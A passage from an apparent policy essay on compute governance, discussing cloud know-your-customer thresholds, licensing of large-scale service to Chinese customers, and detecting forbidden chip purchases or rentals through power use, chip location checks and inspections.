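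The number of large customers has also grown since 2023. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which implies that a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover many more than a handful of customers. Egan and Heim anticipated this and recommended regular reviews. A review could raise the threshold, or lower it because more efficient training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

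Some critics would instead ban Chinese customers from American cloud services. Egan and Heim opposed this in 2023, partly because customers might turn to providers that the United States can't observe. The government has since chosen a middle course. Its November rule requires a licence for large-scale service, and officials decide applications case by case. If officials refuse many applications, some of the demand may well move to Chinese chips, which American providers' records won't cover.

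### Checks that need no payment data

Several other methods could catch a purchase that payment monitoring missed, but mostly when the buyer owns the chips. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images and electricity use among these methods. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 3,200 chips needed to do 10²⁵ FLOP in three months would draw about 4.5 megawatts. That might look odd in a warehouse with no declared computers, but it would be a small part of the normal load in a large commercial data centre. Checking chips' locations would be more useful against smuggling, because it could reveal a chip smuggled to Shenzhen whether the buyer paid by bank transfer or in Monero. It would not reveal a forbidden rental, since the rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

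Inspections could catch both. Inspectors who find undeclared chips don't need to know how the owner paid for them, and an insider can tip them off about where to look, as apparently happened with the New Jersey warehouse. At a commercial data centre, where thousands of chips are supposed to be there, inspectors would need the provider's account and usage records to learn whether one customer had used them for a forbidden run.
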